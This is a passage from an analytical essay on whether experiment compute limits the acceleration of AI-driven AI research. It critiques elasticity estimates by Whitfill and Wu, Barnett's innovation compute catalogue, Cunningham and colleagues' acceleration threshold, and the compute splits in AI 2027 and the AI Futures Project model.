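With the growth rates in the example, progress accelerates only if labour's weight is above about 0.62. Company budgets suggest that it is lower. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its budget to get the most research for its money, each input's share of spending equals its weight in the equation. Ho and Whitfill guess that compute takes 59% to 75% of research spending, which leaves 25% to 41% for labour. MiniMax's accounts for 2025 show that it spent five times as much on training compute as on research staff. If only half of that compute went to experiments, labour's weight there was about 0.29.

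Budgets may be a poor guide to the weights once AI does the research. They reflect what companies believed about the value of researchers and chips at current prices, and the companies may have been wrong. Labour's share of spending could also change if AI researchers became very cheap, because it stays the same only if labour and compute can replace each other exactly as easily as the equation assumes.

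## 2025 and 2026: studies that put experiment compute in

Whitfill and Wu used data from AI labs to estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily researchers can replace experiment compute. The production equation in the previous section sets σ at 1. If σ is above 1, AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips, but if it is below 1, that limit would eventually stop the acceleration. Most earlier evidence on σ came from other industries, such as manufacturing.

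### Inferring σ from prices

Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If labs can easily use compute in place of researchers, they should have responded by using far more compute per employee. Whitfill and Wu looked for this response at DeepMind (2014–2024), OpenAI (2016–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). Their regressions use 27 company-years, although those ranges contain only 25.

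| Quantity | How Whitfill and Wu obtained it |
|---|---|
| Staff | PitchBook headcounts, which combine researchers with other employees |
| Wages | Accounts for DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018); otherwise job postings, salary websites and news reports |
| Training compute | Epoch AI's FLOP estimates, added up by company and year; a year without a major release repeats the previous year's figure |
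| Research compute | One third of training compute |
| Price of compute | Cloud rental prices per FLOP for the chips each lab probably used |

Whitfill and Wu took wages from company accounts for only 13 of the company-years. For most of the others, they looked up the salary of a mid-level researcher and assumed it was 40% of total pay.

They then estimated this equation:

ln(research compute / staff) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + a constant for each lab

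The equation assumes that each lab chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wants to do. Whitfill and Wu found a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, a lab uses about 28% more compute per employee when pay rises 10% relative to the price of compute. Compute and labour would then be strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips would not by itself prevent an acceleration.

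### Total compute or frontier-size experiments

This baseline version measures experiments by the total compute they use. Whitfill and Wu also considered that labs may need experiments close to the size of their largest model. In that case, what matters is how many such experiments a lab can afford:

number of frontier-size experiments = x × research compute / training compute

The term x accounts for learning from smaller runs. If a run with a thousandth of the frontier model's compute is as informative as a full-size run, x is 1,000.

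If experiment compute grows fourfold in a year and the frontier run grows fivefold, the experiment input quadruples in the baseline version but falls by 20% in the frontier version, because 4/5 is 0.8. After three such years, the lab can run only about half as many frontier-size experiments as at the start. Better algorithms don't help, since they save compute on the experiments and the frontier run alike.

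Prices also move in opposite directions in the two versions, because a unit of compute has become cheaper while a frontier-size experiment has become more expensive. If the price per FLOP falls by a quarter in a year and the frontier run grows fivefold, a full-size experiment costs 3.75 times as much. In the baseline version, labs bought much more of an input that was getting cheaper, which suggests that compute and labor are substitutes. In the frontier version, they kept buying an input whose price was rising faster than wages, which suggests that they could not do without it.

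To estimate the frontier version, Whitfill and Wu added training compute to the right-hand side of the regression. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers would achieve nothing without more frontier-size experiments.

They repeated both estimates with different samples and methods (standard errors in brackets):

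| Sample or method | σ, total compute | σ, frontier-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Using only wage differences linked to local pay | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

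The baseline estimate is less stable than Whitfill and Wu suggest when they describe the results as qualitatively similar. With the alternative compute prices, σ drops just below 1, the value that separates substitutes from complements. For 2020 onwards, the estimate is less than one standard error above 1.

### What the one-third assumption does to the estimates

The frontier estimates contain no independent information about experiments, although they look more stable. Research compute is fixed at a third of training compute, so every lab in the data has enough compute for the same number of frontier-size experiments every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that the frontier estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason.

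The problem is serious in the regression because training compute appears on both sides. The left-hand side is training compute divided by three and by staff numbers. Once the regression controls for training compute, only staff numbers are left to explain, so the −0.10 is the response of headcount to relative prices, with the sign reversed. Any other fixed ratio of research to training compute would have given the same number.

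This also weakens the main statistical argument for the frontier version. Whitfill and Wu point out that adding training compute should not change σ if total compute is the right measure, and it changed σ enormously. But a large change was likely anyway, because they had used the same training compute series to construct research compute.

The company figures suggest that one third is far too low. Whitfill and Wu took the ratio from OpenAI's separate budget lines for research and training, but applied it to the training compute of released models, which was only a small part of the training line. Denain and Wu estimate that for every dollar OpenAI spent on final training runs, it spent about $9 on other development compute. The figure is about $7 for Z.ai and $3.40 for MiniMax.

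Using a constant ratio of nine instead of one third would not change either estimate of σ, because the regressions depend only on how the ratio changes over time. If the ratio rose by 20% a year while pay rose by 40% a year relative to the price of compute, the baseline σ would be about 0.5 higher (ln 1.2 / ln 1.4). If the ratio fell at a similar rate, σ would be about 0.5 lower. In the frontier version, a changing ratio would give the regression the variation in the number of experiments that it now lacks. Data on each lab's final-run share over several years would therefore improve this study far more than a better figure for any single year.

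Davidson argues in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that labour can replace compute more easily in AI research than estimates from other fields suggest. He thinks there is a good chance that a compute shortage would slow an acceleration only in its late stages. The baseline supports this view but the frontier version contradicts it, so his argument depends on whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest model.

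### How much compute published ideas needed

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the models they built on. For each innovation, he used the paper that introduced it to add up the FLOP spent training every model in its development, including ablations.

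Many of the totals were small. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 at 25% utilisation would finish in about 45 hours. FlashAttention, a faster way to do one of the transformer's main calculations, took 6.2 × 10^20. Nine of the 36 innovations used almost no FLOP, often because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and could be checked without training a model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for training across many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

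Among the innovations that did need substantial compute, the amount needed grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38). Barnett rounds this to a yearly doubling in the abstract. The processing speed of the hardware developers used grew 2.14-fold a year. Computing performance per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so developers were also spending more on each innovation.

Frontier training runs grew even faster, by four- to fivefold a year since 2010 according to Cunningham and colleagues. The compute behind a published innovation therefore fell by 37% to 49% a year as a fraction of the frontier run, and it fell even at the top of Barnett's interval. If every useful experiment had to be a fixed fraction of the frontier run, the two would have grown at the same rate. The comparison suggests that experiments have to grow as models grow, but more slowly, a result between Whitfill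 and Wu's two versions.

The main weakness of this comparison is that Barnett counted only the paper that introduced each idea. Labs may use much more compute on later scaling trials, which are the experiments most likely to grow as frontier models do. His totals also leave out post-training, failed experiments, earlier research that each innovation built on, and innovations that closed labs never published.

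Judging by the company figures, these omissions seem very large. If Barnett's trend continues, the median innovation that needs substantial compute will take about 10^24 FLOP in 2028, and extending the trend backwards gives about 2.4 × 10^22 for 2024. The $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent outside final runs that year would have bought enough compute to develop roughly 80,000 innovations of that size at 25% utilisation, or 33,000 at 10%. OpenAI plainly did not make that many in a year, so most of the money must have paid for things that Barnett's method leaves out, such as failures, larger trials, synthetic data and work on products.

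Barnett used his catalogue to study whether governments could slow the development of better algorithms by limiting access to compute. He found that researchers could still have developed about half of the innovations if they had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to the capacity of eight H100s. He concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and notes that researchers under a limit would probably use their compute more carefully. His conclusion is less secure for choosing among ideas than for coming up with them, because a lab may have to test 50 ideas to find one that works, and a limit that permits the successful experiment may not permit the other 49.

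### Experiment compute in the September 2026 model

Both Whitfill and Wu are among the co-authors of Cunningham and colleagues' paper, which calls their earlier findings on substitution inconclusive. The newer paper doesn't depend on a single value of σ. Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, experiment compute and the inference that runs AI researchers into one measure, research effort. As in the previous section, its growth is a weighted average, here with shares of spending as the weights:

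growth of research effort = S_L × growth of labour + S_E × growth of experiment compute + S_K × growth of research inference

They then ask how much research effort must rise with each improvement in AI for progress to accelerate without more chips or people. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Their condition is:

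(growth of software efficiency / growth of research effort) × (gain in research effort per index point) × 6.5 > 1

The 6.5 is the number of index points models gain each time effective compute rises about 2.7-fold (one natural-logarithm unit), estimated by comparing models' scores with their training compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the first term is 1. Progress then accelerates if one more index point raises research effort by at least 15%.

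Cunningham and colleagues compare this with a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Models had gained 16 index points since early 2025, when the benefit was probably close to zero, so the reported gain works out to about 9% per point. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and conclude that the feedback was still too weak for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it has been getting stronger.

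The fourfold gain applies to people's work, not to the experiments. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, experiment compute stays the same and σ is 1, making labour four times as productive raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per index point. With a lower σ, the gain would be smaller still, because experiments would become scarcer relative to labour.

Experiment compute also affects the 15% threshold, through the growth of research effort. The world's stock of AI chips, which Cunningham and colleagues use as a stand-in for experiment compute, grew about 3.3-fold a year, and they rounded this to a tripling. Growth may have been faster at Anthropic, where spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold in the year to the first half of 2026. The table shows how the threshold changes if labour triples each year and has a weight of one third, experiment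 compute has a weight of two thirds, and research inference is negligible:

| Yearly growth of experiment compute | Yearly growth of software efficiency | Gain per index point needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3-fold | 12% |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 15% |
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 20% |
| 5-fold | 10-fold | 10% |

The fivefold rows are illustrative, because Anthropic's spending covers more than experiments and can grow faster than compute. The last row uses the previous section's tenfold estimate of software progress, and it shows why analysts should not update experiment compute without also updating software progress. The tripling of software efficiency comes from a 2024 study, and if labs have since increased their experiments much faster, their software may also have improved faster.

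The paper cites the estimates of spending shares for OpenAI, MiniMax, Z.ai and Olmo 3, along with an older estimate that about a third of the cost of developing models went to researchers' pay. To find out how far labour can replace experiments, it suggests asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice the compute, or both. Such a survey would be much cheaper than a trial that randomly assigns staff and compute to teams, but managers may not know the answer.

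### The AI 2027 forecast

Forecasters also need estimates of experiment compute for future years, so they have relied on judgement. Dean (2025) wrote *Compute Forecast* for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. He estimated how a leading AI company would divide its compute, using OpenAI as the model, and called this part of the work "a best guess not an informed forecast".

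| Use of compute | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 35% |
| AI systems doing research | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 4% |

In Dean's scenario, AI systems make research labour abundant, so experiment compute becomes the bottleneck and the company moves compute from training and serving to experiments. It keeps the share of compute used to run AI researchers at 6%, because there wouldn't be enough chips for the experiments of any more.

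The forecast for total compute has held up fairly well. Dean expected the company to have the equivalent of a million H100s on average in 2025, and OpenAI probably had about 900,000. His figures for 2026 spending, $30 billion in one table and $40 billion in another, were too low. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion.

Dean's split of development compute fits the company figures much less well. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took about 7% of OpenAI's total compute spending in 2024, while Dean gave training runs 40%. His supporting example also falls short of 40%. In it, 100,000 H100s spend four months on pre-training and two and a half months on reinforcement learning, which averages about 54,000 chips over the year, or 22% of the 250,000 he assumes.

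Part of the gap could come from different definitions, because Dean's figure for training runs may include large models that OpenAI never released. He also wrote six months before Epoch AI published its breakdown of OpenAI's spending. But if experiments account for the whole difference of 33 percentage points, they already used 37% of OpenAI's compute in 2024, slightly more than their share in the scenario for late 2027.

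A starting share of 37% would remove much of the growth in experiment compute from the scenario. Dean's figures imply a rise from 10,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to about 5.25 million in late 2027, a 525-fold increase. With the higher starting share, the increase is only 57-fold, or about 3.3-fold a year instead of 6.4-fold. A lab that already uses a third of its chips for experiments can't multiply that share by nine when AI systems take over the research, so it would depend much more on new chips and on making better use of each experiment.

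The newer figures would also change other rows. Serving customers took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, against Dean's 30%. His figure for AI systems doing research, about 4% of development compute in 2025, may have been too high at first and then too low. Internal coding inference can't have taken more than 1% of OpenAI's research compute before it rose 100-fold in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's accounts are closer to the forecast, with at least 66% going to training, research and internal use, against Dean's 70% for 2026. But they can't be used to confirm the 6% for experiments, which matters most to the scenario.

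### The AI Futures Project's newer model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replaced its forecasting models in December 2025. The new model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), gives experiment compute a more explicit role and separates two skills. Automated coding lets a lab set up experiments faster, but the gains shrink as the lab runs short of compute for them. Research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from the results, gets more progress out of each experiment. The fastest simulated accelerations therefore usually come from better taste, which can keep improving without extra chips.

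The group says that only some of the model's parameters come from data and that "the rest are intuitive guesses". One of these guesses is how fast research would progress if coding labour were unlimited and only experiment compute and taste held it back. Its 90% range is 2 to 201. The group also makes assumptions about how companies will divide their compute, instead of calculating the best division.

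In the newer model, full automation of coding arrives about three to five years later than in the group's earlier one. The group attributes the later date mainly to better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research, and less to new evidence.

Company disclosures would affect this model's results mostly by revealing how fast experiment compute has grown. The results depend on how much extra research effort each further gain in capability takes. If labs' experiment compute grew faster than their total compute, past gains took more effort than total compute suggests, and an acceleration is more likely to fade. If it grew more slowly, the opposite is true. The shares for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai each cover a single year, so they can't show which happened.

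Better data on past experiments would not settle how AI systems would use a fixed supply of chips. Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, notes that a lab with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs less compute, a possibility the model leaves out. Partly for that reason, he puts the chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within a year at 30%, compared with the 26% the model gives with his parameters.
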